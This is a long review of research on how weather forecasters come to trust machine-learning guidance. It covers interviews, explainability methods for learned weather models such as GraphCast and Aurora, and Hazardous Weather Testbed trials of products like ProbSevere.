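Eleven of the 16 forecasters trusted the products more after reading about the developers. They mentioned the reputations of the institutions and, above all, that the team included people with forecasting experience. The other five said it made no difference, partly because they did not keep track of who had developed their other guidance.

A colleague's good experience with a product seems to make forecasters more open to it, but they perhaps still need to test it themselves before they trust it. Wirz and colleagues observed that a good experience with one AI product, even second-hand, strongly improved forecasters' views of AI in general. Yet one of the 16 forecasters said that a recommendation would persuade them to look at a model, but not to believe in it until they had tried it a couple of times.

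### Time on shift

Forecasters have more guidance than they can look at. During a severe storm they have no time to study how each product works, and they would rather learn this in training before the season. One forecaster sometimes reviews past events to see whether a new tool would have helped. Another praised a web page from the Storm Prediction Center because it gathers many storm ingredients in one place.

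Forecasters can therefore trust a product and still not use it. They were immediately enthusiastic about the storm-mode product because no other guidance did the same job. They saw the hail product as similar to one they already had, as its developers had intended. A new hail forecast is worth checking on shift only if it is better or quicker to use than the familiar one.

### Trust in global learned models

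The storm and fog products were prototypes that each covered a single hazard. McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* summarises an early test of how people perceive learned models of the whole atmosphere. In April and May 2024, participants in an American testbed compared seven-day forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet with those from the GFS. All three learned models started from the GFS's initial conditions. Participants looked at winds, pressure patterns and temperatures in the area where severe weather was likely, and rated how closely each forecast resembled the GFS analysis for that day.

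The GFS had the highest average rating and was the favourite on 11 of 20 days. GraphCast was the favourite on four days, and its average rating was statistically similar to the GFS's, while the other two learned models rated lower. Forecasters and non-forecasters both rated the GFS best overall and GraphCast best of the learned models. Using the GFS's own analysis as the truth may have helped the GFS slightly, though probably not by much at seven days.

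Participants preferred the GFS more often than it had the better objective score. McGovern suggests they liked its more realistic detail. People who mistake the sharpness of a physics-based map for accuracy will rely too little on a learned model's smoother one. The learned models also changed more from run to run and from day to day, which was a better reason for caution.

The participants also rated the factors that affect their trust in global learned models. They rated knowing the developers as least important, and most of the other factors as about equally important. This seems to conflict with the rise in trust among 11 forecasters after they read about the developers. Perhaps good credentials reassure people who see them, even if few would look for them. Recommendations mattered more to researchers and model developers than to forecasters, which fits the forecasters' insistence on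 trying things themselves.

These ratings describe attitudes before learned models entered daily service. In 2024, participants thought the models were impressive but not yet ready for operational use. GDMI's success with hurricane tracks since then may have changed some minds. Most of the research on trust also comes from people connected with one American institute, directed by McGovern, that aims to develop trustworthy AI for weather and climate. The findings may not apply to services where forecasters have different training, workloads or freedom to depart from the guidance.

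The success of AI models has not removed forecasters' unease about how opaque they are. In the NPR story, Lowry called Google DeepMind's model by far the best-performing computer model that forecasters had ever seen, but he also described AI models as a "black box" because forecasters don't know why they get a forecast right or wrong. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said that this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable", since they like to know why an answer is right. These are only two experts, and neither issues the official forecast, but their views show that people can be very confident in a model's performance and still be uneasy about having nothing else to base that confidence on.

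Forecasters whom Cains and colleagues interviewed differed on whether they needed to know how a model worked. One said they would "latch on" to a model that performed well and would not need to know how it worked. Another refused to trust black boxes until they had understood a model and seen it in action. A third view was that the inner workings matter at first but matter less once forecasters trust the model. That view suits a model that stays the same for years, but after a major update forecasters have to examine the inner workings again.

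### A judgement made by the user

*(Re)Conceptualizing trustworthy AI* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on trust between people, trust in automation, and trust and risk. It argues that trustworthiness is perceptual, meaning that users judge whether, when and how far to trust a model's output, even if the developers have met every official standard. Trustworthiness also depends on context, so the same user may judge the same model differently when time is short or the stakes are high. The paper rejects the view, common among developers, that they can engineer trustworthiness into a system by making it accurate, reliable and transparent. NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, likewise describes trustworthiness as a judgement that people make about an AI system and not a property of the system.

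The interviews support this as a description of how people behave. Forecasters who read the same slide about the HRRR reached opposite conclusions. They also wanted different information in training than on shift. A developer who only improves a model's scores could therefore build an accurate product that nobody uses.

If trustworthiness is only what the user perceives, though, it is hard to call any forecaster's trust misplaced, because a model that a forecaster wrongly believes in is still trustworthy to that forecaster. Trust calibration also requires the model's actual reliability in the situation, which does not depend on anyone's opinion. McGovern's definition is compatible with this, because it defines trustworthiness as an assessment of how far something *should* be trusted, and an assessment can be wrong. It seems best to use "perceived trustworthiness" for the forecaster's judgement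 and "reliability" for the model's record. Context affects both, as the uneven record of AIFS on cyclones shows.

The interviews measured only perceived trustworthiness. Nobody had to issue a warning based on the hail product, so a rating of 8 out of 10 had no consequences. The researchers recommend comparing what forecasters say with what they do in training and on shift. There is reason to expect a difference, because the Navy forecasters on Whidbey Island made much the same checks even when they judged the models to be doing badly.

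## Do explanations of a learned model help forecasters?

Forecasters who are uneasy about an opaque model might rely on it more sensibly if they could see why it produced each forecast. Explainable AI methods try to show this by identifying the inputs or internal features that led a learned model to its output. Separate evidence is needed that an explanation is faithful to what the model computed, that it appeals to forecasters, and that it improves their forecasts, because none of these guarantees the next.

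### What forecasters ask for

Forecasters and developers seem to mean different things by "explainable". Forecasters may simply mean that they can explain the forecast to someone else, such as a county official. Cains and colleagues asked more than 25 US forecasters what "trustworthy", "explainable" and "interpretable" meant to them when applied to AI guidance. In the preliminary results, forecasters talked about their own experience with a product, its interface, and whether they would mention it to colleagues, emergency managers and broadcasters, whereas the research literature on AI concentrates on performance and technical understanding.

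Korean forecasters made more specific requests. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a year of meetings about a learned model that predicts rain from radar images one to six hours ahead. Forecasters wanted to know how well the model does in different types of rain and how far to trust the forecast at each location. Their only request about the model's reasoning was to see the precursors behind a forecast, so that they would know which places to watch.

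### Shuffling inputs and sharing out credit

Permutation importance is the simplest of the main methods. Suppose a trained model predicts hail from ten inputs, and a researcher has several hundred past days with known outcomes. The researcher scores the model on those days, then shuffles one input, such as wind shear, so that each day gets the shear from another day, and scores the model again. The drop in score is the importance of shear. Repeating this for each input ranks the inputs by their importance across the whole set of days, but it doesn't explain the forecast for any particular day.

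In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) review a river-flow forecast that used a related method. The forecast's developers compared each input with randomly shuffled copies and kept only the inputs that consistently did better than the copies.

Shapley values explain a single forecast. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model with n inputs, the value for input i is:

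φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. f(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have today's values and the rest have reference values, such as their averages.

Take an invented rain model with two inputs, moisture and rising air. With both at their averages it predicts 2 mm. With today's moisture alone it predicts 6 mm, with today's rising air alone 4 mm, and with both 20 mm. Each set gets a weight of one half:

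moisture = ½ × (6 − 2) + ½ × (20 − 4) = 10 mm

rising air = ½ × (4 − 2) + ½ × (20 − 6) = 8 mm

The two values add up to 18 mm, the difference between today's forecast and the reference forecast. Most of that rain comes from moisture and rising air acting together, and the method splits this joint contribution equally between them. A forecaster who sees only "moisture 10, rising air 8" can't tell that either one alone would have produced very little.

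Hunt and Turner used Shapley values with a model of the low-pressure systems that bring monsoon rain to South Asia. According to Higgs and colleagues, the results suggested how these systems intensify. Calculating Shapley values exactly takes twice as long with each added input. Twenty inputs require about a million model runs, and a global model has millions of inputs, so researchers use approximations or gradients instead.

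### Gradient maps

A gradient map shows how much a small change to the starting state at each place would alter a forecast. To make one, a researcher picks one number from the forecast, such as the average wind energy over a bay on Thursday. Software then works backwards through the model's calculations and finds how sensitive that number is to every input in one pass. Researchers who use physics-based models have long done the same with an adjoint model, which helps them trace forecast errors to their source and decide where extra observations would help most.

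A learned model's gradient map can therefore be compared with a physics-based one. Higgs and colleagues describe such a comparison by Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025), who mapped the gradient of wind energy over the Bay of Biscay for the cyclone Xynthia. In both maps, the main influence on the storm's strengthening was the same narrow filament of moisture, although the learned model's map was smoother.

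The same review covers a less reassuring comparison by Tian and colleagues (2026). GraphCast, a global learned model from Google DeepMind, exaggerated the effect of moisture about tenfold and lacked the upstream pattern expected from physics. The gradients were numerically exact, so the maps accurately represented a model that had learned something physically wrong.

*Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) uses gradients to trace which observations affect a forecast from GraphDOP, a model trained directly on observations. Higgs and colleagues report that the patterns of influence made physical sense even though the model was given no physics.

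A plain gradient describes only the effect of small changes to today's state. Integrated gradients, a related method, adds up the gradient along a path from a reference state to today's, and so divides the difference between the forecasts from those two states among the inputs. In *GeoXplain*, Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) applied it to a humidity forecast for Zurich from Aurora, Microsoft's learned model. Warm air to the southeast raised the predicted humidity, and temperatures near Lyon lowered it. For later forecast steps, the influential areas lay farther away and upwind, over western France and northern Spain.

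A forecaster would find this account plausible, but Koprolin and colleagues warn that visual agreement of this kind is not enough evidence of a physical mechanism. They haven't yet evaluated the tool with weather scientists.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers have recently begun to look inside weather models for recognisable phenomena. GraphCast calculates on a mesh of 40,962 points, and at each point a layer of the model holds 512 numbers. These numbers mean little individually, so MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express them as a combination of at most 32 "features" from a list of 4,096. Because so few features are active at once, a person can check where and when each one is active.

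One feature tracked tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin. It scored 0.48 out of a possible 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while the best single number scored 0.01. Other features tracked the extent of sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs.

MacMillan and Ouellette then turned the cyclone feature up or down at every step of a forecast for Hurricane Ida in 2021. The predicted storm became stronger or weaker but kept roughly to its path, and its winds and pressures stayed in balance. The largest increase, 50%, produced an impossible runaway storm. The experiment is better evidence than a matching map because it shows that the feature affects the forecast.

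Some features match no weather and stay fixed to points on the mesh. When Gu and Last (2026) switched off one of these in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, GraphCast's error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface two days ahead rose by 19%. Switching off another feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference. An explanation that lists only recognisable weather phenomena will therefore leave out part of what GraphCast's skill depends on.

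Gu and Last also tried to correct GraphCast's tendency to predict too little strengthening in tropical cyclones. They amplified a feature associated with deep convection in seven storms. With the best setting for each storm, the error in central pressure fell by a median of 51%. But a forecaster can't know the best setting in advance. When Gu and Last chose the setting for each storm using the other six, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the 6.4 hPa of the unmodified forecast. Using a feature associated with low-level rotation gave a much lower error of 2.5 hPa, but an ordinary bias correction gave 2.3 hPa.

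All these errors are measured against ERA5, the archive of past weather, in which the central pressures of these storms were more than 40 hPa too high. The method's remaining appeal is that it changes the whole predicted storm consistently, while the bias correction changes one number.

Forecasters would also find it hard to get used to a display of such features. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only the random starting point. All five spread information about cyclones over several features, but the particular features and their ranking differed. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, one autoencoder's leading feature was weak and patchy while the storm was developing, when forecasters need the most help, and clear once the storm was powerful.

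### Are the explanations faithful?

One way to test an explanation is to erase the inputs it ranks highest and measure how quickly the model's accuracy falls. Kim and colleagues used this test to choose among several explanation methods for their radar model, and integrated gradients did best. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) compares a new method with four standard gradient methods on 100 weather events, and the new method scored highest for faithfulness both one and five steps ahead. However, erasing a patch of the atmosphere leaves a state that could never occur, and the forecast may get worse for that reason rather than because the erased inputs were important.

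Koprolin and colleagues made a more basic check by replacing Aurora's trained parameters with random ones. The patterns in their maps disappeared, as they should, because patterns that remained would have reflected the weather rather than the model.

Explanations can be tested more strictly on a problem with a known answer. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021), Mamalakis and colleagues built such a problem by making the output a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so that each input's true contribution is known. They trained a network on this artificial data and compared the explanations with the true contributions. Gradients were suitable for estimating how sensitive the output is to an input, but not how much the input contributes to it. If the output is twice the input, the gradient is always 2, but the input contributes 10 when its value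 is 5 and nothing when its value is 0. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which work on images and maps. In these tests the inputs' contributions simply add up, but the effects of moisture and rising air on the weather do not.

Higgs and colleagues tested a network on the Lorenz system, in which the inputs do interact. The system consists of three equations that give a simplified picture of convection and behave chaotically. Because the equations are known, the true sensitivities can be calculated without the network. The network's forecasts were almost perfect overall, but its explanations differed most from the physics in the stable regions, where it forecast best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well. This result is a reason not to assume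 that a model with excellent scores has learned the right physics, though nobody has yet tested whether the same is true of operational weather models.

The Lorenz test also showed that faithful explanations of the same forecast can look quite different. Higgs and colleagues found three groups of explanation methods, each measuring something different. With one exception, the sizes of a method's values correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the physical reference for its own group, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched reference.

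The reference state matters just as much. In another study by Mamalakis and colleagues, a network estimated the global temperature for 2022. The explanation highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans when the reference was the climate of 1850 to 1880, and the tropics and subtropics when it was zero degrees. Both explanations are correct, but the first addresses why 2022 was warmer than the earlier period, and the second addresses why the temperature was 15°C rather than zero. A forecaster who sees a coloured map without its reference can't tell which of these it explains.

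Weather variables are also strongly correlated, which can make several explanation methods misleading. For example, humidity at 1.5 km and humidity at 3 km usually rise and fall together. If a model uses both, shuffling the values of one barely reduces its accuracy because the other provides much the same information. Permutation importance may therefore rank both low even when humidity is crucial. Computing Shapley values requires running the model with today's humidity at one level and average humidity at the other, a combination that may never occur in nature.

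An explanation can also divide credit between correlated inputs arbitrarily. Suppose the humidity inputs for two levels of the atmosphere are always equal. One model multiplies the first by 10 and ignores the second, while another multiplies each by 5. Their forecasts are identical, but their faithful explanations differ, and neither explanation shows which level matters in the atmosphere. Hunt and Turner removed inputs until no remaining pair had a correlation of 0.5 or more. That is practical for a short list of inputs but not for a global model, in which neighbouring grid points have similar values. Higgs and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much correlation distorts explanations of realistic models.

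### Do forecasters like them?

Kim and colleagues showed three prototype displays to four forecasters at Korea's weather service. The first gave only the model's predictions, and the second added explanations. The third simplified the explanations and added weather maps that the model does not use, so that forecasters could check its reasoning against other evidence. The forecasters rated the second and third displays more trustworthy than the first.

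They were less keen on the individual explanations. They found the maps of the model's reasoning hard to understand, even though the method behind them had scored best on the test of faithfulness. They also doubted they would use these maps or the confidence display in practice, because both take effort to read and forecasters often have to decide quickly. The maps and the confidence display were two of the three things forecasters had asked for at the start.

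Four people are too few to settle much. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase "decision utility", but they collected ratings on a five-point scale and did not score any decisions. Higher trust helps only if the forecasters previously trusted the model too little.

### Do forecasts improve?

A weather service could test whether explanations help by giving forecasters the same archived cases with and without them, including plenty in which the guidance was wrong, and scoring the results. None of the weather studies above did this. Experiments on other tasks give some idea of what to expect.

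In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations did not improve the results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Their participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as long as solving the problem, it saves no effort, so people may accept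 the advice without checking.

The two results would have very different effects at a forecast desk. The invented forecaster described earlier follows the guidance on 88 of the 90 shifts when it is right and 7 of the 10 when it is wrong, and gets 91 forecasts right if every departure from wrong guidance succeeds. If an explanation is merely persuasive, the forecaster might follow the guidance on 89 of the 90 shifts when it is right and 9 of the 10 when it is wrong, and the total would fall to 90. If the explanation instead exposes errors, the forecaster might still follow right guidance on 88 shifts but wrong guidance on only 4, and the total would rise to 94.

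When guidance is very accurate, an explanation that is merely persuasive could still raise forecasters' average score, because it would stop them from making harmful changes to good forecasts. But they would do worse on the rare days when the guidance was wrong. Experiments should therefore report results separately for right and wrong guidance.

Most explanations of weather models are harder to check than a path through a maze. A forecaster can see whether a path runs into a wall, but not whether temperatures near Lyon should have lowered the model's humidity forecast for Zurich. Gradient maps may be more useful, because they show where an error in the starting analysis would change the forecast most. For a storm like Xynthia, the forecaster could compare the filament of moisture in the analysis with satellite data. A misplaced filament would be a specific reason to doubt the forecast, though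 the forecast could still be wrong for other reasons if the filament is in the right place.

### Would other information serve forecasters better?

A forecaster on shift could reasonably prefer a good record of the model's errors, a reliable estimate of today's uncertainty and a few similar past cases over an explanation of the model's reasoning. The first three bear directly on whether to rely on the forecast, whereas a forecaster given an explanation still has to work out what it implies about reliability. US forecasters gave verification great weight when they judged the storm products, and two of the three Korean requests were for information about performance and confidence.

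A small addition to a model can also improve its confidence estimates. Kim and colleagues' radar model was overconfident, so they trained a small extra network to make its probabilities less extreme without changing which category of rain it predicted. For forecasts six hours ahead, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.32 to almost zero, but at four hours it was still 0.17. Forecasters already know how to use probabilities, although the four who saw the confidence display doubted that they would use it.

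A track record is useful only if it includes enough relevant cases. One hour ahead, the radar model did best on inland cyclones, the rain type with the fewest labelled samples (24). Track records are shortest for rare events and newly retrained models, so that is where forecasters most need another basis for judgment.

Studying how a model works can sometimes reveal a limit before it causes a bad forecast. Kim and colleagues used integrated gradients to find that the radar model's rain prediction for a given spot uses data from up to about 150 km away. Rain moving at 60 km/h covers that distance in two and a half hours, so they suspect that predictions for about three hours ahead or more may be guesses. A forecaster could learn this in training and apply it on the first shift with the model, without using explanation maps.

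Similar past cases can serve as an explanation of a model's forecast. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) describes such a system, built with experts from Korea's weather service. Examples are more familiar to forecasters than coloured maps of contributions, but someone has to define which past days count as similar. Days that look alike to a forecaster may have quite different internal features in the model. A search based on those features is probably the better guide to how the model will behave, but the forecaster may not see why the chosen days are similar.

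## What happened when forecasters tried machine-learning hazard products in testbeds?

Weather services try out experimental products in testbeds, which are organised trials on live or archived weather. Researchers watch forecasters use the products and can learn things that they can't learn by asking for opinions. The Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, is a joint project of NOAA's severe-storms laboratory, the Storm Prediction Center and the local forecast office. Trials there suggest that learned products can improve outlooks for tornadoes, large hail and damaging winds a few hours ahead. There is less evidence that they improve warnings for individual storms, and little sign that they save forecasters time.

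### How a trial runs

The testbed's Spring Forecasting Experiment, which began in 2000, deals mainly with outlooks from an hour to several days ahead. *Advancing Hazardous Weather Prediction in the 2024 NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 160 participants over five weeks that year, including researchers as well as forecasters, with 68 of the participants online. A separate programme imitates the work of a local forecast office and deals with warnings, which forecasters issue minutes before a storm strikes. More than 400 National Weather Service forecasters took part during its first decade.

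*Spring Forecasting Experiment 2025* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment's daily routine. Participants review the previous day's storms at 8:30 a.m., then spend an hour and a half in three groups, rating experimental products against what happened. They write outlooks together before lunch and short-range forecasts individually in the afternoon.

Live weather makes a trial realistic, but a quiet week can leave forecasters with little to do. Researchers also replay archived storms as though they were happening, which lets several forecasters work on the same case. In a "data-denial" trial, forecasters make some forecasts without the product, and researchers compare these with forecasts made with it. Researchers can also log every click, give forecasters a questionnaire on workload, or ask them to rate the product. To learn whether the product made forecasts more accurate,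 they must compare the forecasts with the weather that occurred.

### Sharing the work on storm warnings

ProbSevere estimates the probability that a thunderstorm will produce severe weather in the next hour. It combines data from radar, satellites and a short-range physics-based model, draws an outline around each storm, and updates about every two minutes. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes four years of trials in which forecasters used automated guidance to issue probabilities for individual storms. The guidance included ProbSevere from 2015.

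The trial ran for three weeks each year. Over the four years it had 30 forecaster places, three of them filled by returning participants. On the first four days of each week, the forecasters worked on one archived event and one live event a day. Emergency managers joined in 2015 and used the forecasts to make simulated decisions, such as whether to sound sirens.

A forecaster could produce a storm forecast entirely by hand or leave it entirely to the software. The forecaster could also draw the storm's outline and keep some of the other automated elements, or keep the automated outline and change other elements.

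In 2015 forecasters produced about 60% of their forecasts by hand. In 2016 they kept the automated outline in more than 80%, although ProbSevere had changed little. Karstens and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools forecasters had for working with ProbSevere's output. In 2016, for example, some forecasters redrew an automated outline, but the software discarded their changes when they issued the forecast. The 80% figure therefore overstates how often forecasters were content with the automated outline. Researchers who use such logs to measure trust need to account for what the software made easy or impossible.

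When forecasters shared the work with the software, they changed some elements much more often than others:

| Element of the automated forecast | Share of forecasts in which forecasters changed it, 2016 and 2017 |
|---|---|
| Written discussion | More than 80% |
| How the probability changes over time | More than 80% |
| Speed of the storm | 40–50% |
| Direction of the storm | 40–50% |
| Outline of the storm | 10–20% |

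A forecaster could rewrite the discussion without disagreeing with ProbSevere. The forecasters were spending their effort on the part that the six emergency managers who took part in 2017 valued most. All six rated the discussion 10 out of 10 for importance to their decisions, and they considered the probabilities less important.

Forecasters accepted more of ProbSevere's probabilities once the developers improved them. In 2016, the software assumed that a storm's probability would fall at a constant rate, and forecasters used ProbSevere's initial probability about 5% of the time. In 2017, a set of learned models predicted how the probability would change, and usage rose to about 30%.

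The forecasters also relied on automation more for weak storms than for dangerous ones. In 2015 the software produced so many possible tornado areas that forecasters deleted them and started again, and they recommended that people continue to draw tornado forecasts by hand. This division of labour puts human attention where a mistake would do the most harm, but the logs can't show whether that is also where people improve most on the software.

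### Were forecasters right to change the product?

Karstens and colleagues measured how often forecasters changed the automated forecasts, but did not score the results. *Verification and Analysis of Probabilistic Hazards Information Guidance* reports that forecasters in early trials struggled to understand the reasoning behind the automation, which led them to make frequent and "sometimes detrimental" adjustments. Karstens's team had earlier found that automated forecasts could be more reliable than human ones and cover less area unnecessarily, but they did worse on other measures of accuracy.

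In a more direct check using archived cases from 2017, nine forecasters issued 2,428 forecasts for three severe-weather events on the Plains. Researchers then rescored each forecast after removing either the forecaster's widening of the threatened area or all the human changes except the chosen duration.

| Version of the forecast | Share whose area contained a severe-weather report when the weather occurred |
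|---|---|
| As the forecaster issued it | About 75% |
| Without the widening | About 69% |
| Without any human changes | About 70% |

The forecasters' improvement of about five percentage points disappears when the widening is removed. Some widening is sensible because a storm may drift off its predicted path, but a larger area will include more reports even if the forecaster has no insight. It also warns more people unnecessarily, which the analysis did not measure. The automated versions scored more hits 20 to 30 minutes ahead, while the forecasters' versions generally did better more than 35 minutes ahead, when the storm's path is less certain.

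These differences are small given how limited the evidence is. The 2,428 forecasts covered only 186 automatically tracked storms, and many were updates for the same storm. The cases were also dramatic, including isolated rotating storms with obvious radar signatures. The *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025) from CIMSS, the institute that develops the product, lists weaknesses with other kinds of storms. ProbSevere often gives low probabilities to shallow storms and storms with little lightning, and it can lose track of storms in a squall line. Forecasters who know this have good reason to override it in those situations, but the 2017 cases were a poor test of how well they do that.

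Forecasters changed the predicted probabilities only slightly, by a median of about three percentage points, and usually upward. Their median error was slightly smaller than the learned models', but the models were more reliable, meaning that their probabilities better matched how often the predicted outcome occurred. However, the researchers scored both against the probability that ProbSevere gave later, not against the observed weather. A forecaster who correctly expected hail from a storm that ProbSevere underrated would therefore have scored worse.

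### Lead time and workload

CIMSS lists longer warning lead time among ProbSevere's benefits, and testbed forecasters reported whether they had experienced it. Their impressions are useful, but a forecaster can't know when they would have issued the same warning without the product. Measuring the gain requires other forecasters to work on the same storm without ProbSevere.

Karstens and colleagues cite a comparison of automated ProbSevere forecasts with official warnings from April to June 2015. The automated forecasts covered about 80% of severe-weather reports at the time the weather occurred, and the official warnings covered 78%. But the comparison used only automated forecasts that contained a report or were the nearest to one, as if a forecaster had always known which storms to warn for. Fewer than 1% of the automated forecast outlines belonged to storms that produced a report. Much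 of the difficulty in issuing warnings is in choosing which storms to warn for, so the result doesn't show that ProbSevere could replace the forecaster.

Lead times in the 2017 trial were long partly because of how the software set the area of a warning. In 2016 a warning covered only the area where the probability exceeded a threshold the forecaster chose. In 2017 it covered the whole area the storm might cross, so places further along the path received a warning earlier. This gave emergency managers more time to prepare, but some of that time came from warning a larger area rather than recognising the danger sooner.

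The automation did not consistently save time either. In 2014 a forecaster could create and issue a storm forecast in 30 seconds to two minutes. In 2016, when forecasters kept the automated outline most often, forecasts took about a minute longer than in the other years. Karstens and colleagues suspect that awkward controls and two extra tasks slowed forecasters down. Forecasters became faster after the developers changed these in 2017.

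Supervising the automation also created work. When two storms merged or one split, the software could lose track of them, and the forecaster had to decide which outline continued the old storm. The team wrote a procedure that kept the forecaster's last version on the screen until the forecaster could repair it, and an improved tracking method reduced the number of lost tracks. Forecasters who left the outlines to the software seemed to use the time they gained to write more forecasts or study the radar. That could be better than finishing sooner, but the finding came from observing a small group.

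### Forecasts with and without the product

The clearest evidence that learned storm guidance helps forecasters comes from data-denial trials, which compare forecasters who have the guidance with forecasters who don't. In the 2022 Spring Forecasting Experiment, forecasters who used a learned system that predicted tornadoes, large hail and damaging winds produced more reliable and more accurately placed outlooks than those without it. Neither the system nor its explanations reduced their workload.

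Some of these systems post-process output from the Warn-on-Forecast System, an experimental physics-based ensemble that makes 18 forecasts of individual storms on a 3 km grid. Varga, Flora and Potvin (2024), in *Using Machine Learning to Produce Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance*, also report that access to its machine-learning products made testbed outlooks more skilful. They were developing similar guidance, so they had an interest in the claim, but they base it on the experiment's published results.

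The 2024 experiment tested a newer tool in the same way. Participants wrote outlooks for each of the next two hours, with and without a learned product that combines Warn-on-Forecast with ProbSevere. *Improving WoFS-PHI Watch to Warning Severe Weather Guidance* (Martz, 2025) describes the product as predicting hail, wind and tornadoes up to four hours ahead. Earlier work had found it more skilful than learned forecasts based on either source alone. Clark and colleagues describe the comparison, but their summary of the experiment doesn't report its result.

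Even a successful trial of this kind doesn't show whether forecasters improve on the product, because it compares them only with other forecasters. Suppose a product improves the outlooks' Brier score from 0.10 to 0.08. If the product's own probabilities would have scored 0.07, the forecasters still made them worse. Scoring the product alone on the same cases would add little work, and it would connect testbed results with research on the value forecasters add in routine forecasting.

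### Trials of learned weather models

Testbed participants became more favourable to global learned models between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 they preferred the GFS, and one of their concerns was that the learned forecasts often missed small disturbances that can set off storms. Harrison, Supinie and colleagues (2025) report the next year's ratings in *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators*. The organisers hid the models' names, and participants rated every learned model that started from the GFS analysis above the GFS, except Microsoft's Aurora. They rated Pangu-Weather highest in that group. Of the models that started from ECMWF's analysis, they rated AIFS highest and most of the others close to ECMWF's physics-based model.

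It is unclear why the ratings changed from the year before, when participants rated Pangu-Weather below the GFS. The participants and the weather differed, some of the models were new, and people may have become used to smoother maps. Hiding the models' names reduces the effect of reputation, though experienced participants could probably recognise a model as smooth as Aurora. Participants rated how well the models captured large weather systems a week ahead, so the ratings don't show whether the models help anyone forecast hail.

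The starting analysis also affected the ratings. Participants found that GraphCast placed weather systems better when it started from ECMWF's analysis, but tended to make the jet stream too weak when it started from the GFS analysis. A forecaster who has learned to trust GraphCast therefore needs to know which analysis the run started from.

The 2025 experiment also included WoFSCast, a learned model of individual storms that imitates the physics-based Warn-on-Forecast System. It produces an ensemble of 18 six-hour forecasts for an area 900 km across. Redmon (2025), in a presentation on NOAA's work with AI, wrote that WoFSCast "performed very well" in the experiment, but gave no figures. The organisers had planned for participants to compare it with the system it imitates. If a learned copy is as good and needs much less computing power, a forecasting centre could run far more than 18 forecasts.

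For longer lead times, the 2025 products included Colorado State University's learned probabilities of severe weather, based on NOAA's global ensemble. In the formal evaluations, participants rated sets of learned probabilities against one another for days three to seven. This comparison helps developers choose between methods, but it can't show whether forecasters would issue better outlooks with the Colorado State product than without it, or when they should depart from it.

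Results from 2026 are still sparse. NOAA (2026) scheduled talks on that year's AI trials, including one on WoFSCast, for a meeting on 25 August. In *StormNet ranks first outperforming Google and other models*, the forecasting company OpenSnow claims that participants rated its own learned model first for every day from three to seven. The company describes the judges as hundreds of expert forecasters, although the experiment's participants normally include many researchers. The organisers' own report would be better evidence, but even if it confirmed the first place, the ranking would still be based on participants' opinions.

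Trials of learned products for floods and winter weather have produced less evidence about forecasters' performance. NOAA tests products for heavy rain and snow at the Hydrometeorology Testbed, which the Weather Prediction Center runs. The center's *ECSA Testbed Operations Plan 2026* (2026) describes a week-long online trial there, starting on 30 March, with four-hour sessions. The trial examined ways to group similar forecasts in an ensemble and trace their differences, which is useful background for judging guidance, but it didn't test a learned rain forecast.

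### Involving forecasters earlier

Developers make most of the important choices about a product before it reaches a testbed. *Leveraging Co-Production to Bridge Research and Operations in Operational Meteorology* draws on a survey of participants in the 2021 Spring Forecasting Experiment, who judged how important collaboration was at each stage of a product's development. The study uses their answers to propose a process in which researchers and forecasters work together throughout development. People who volunteer for a testbed probably value collaboration more than most, and the survey measured their opinions, not whether collaboration leads to better products.

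The ProbSevere trials give some support for the idea. Over three years, forecasters exposed faults that developers could easily have missed, including the many false tornado areas and the discarded edits, and the developers fixed many of these faults before the next trial. But each year's forecasters used a different system. If performance improves from one year to the next, researchers can't easily tell whether the guidance, the software or the weather was responsible.

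### How far testbed results apply to the forecast desk

Ratings can reveal serious faults even when they don't measure accuracy precisely. In a few weeks of testing in 2024, participants' ratings and objective scores both showed problems in the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, a physics-based model that NOAA planned to introduce at every forecast office in 2025. A change meant to reduce excessive rain had caused the model to miss many dangerous storms. NOAA's modellers reconsidered the design, and NOAA postponed the planned introduction to 2026.

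Rare failures are much harder to find. If a product fails badly on one storm day in 50, an experiment with 20 storm days has about a one-in-three chance of including a failure, and a participant who sees four of those days has about an 8% chance of seeing one. Most participants would see only good forecasts. Their high ratings would be honest, but would give forecasters little help on the days when they most need to know whether to override the guidance.

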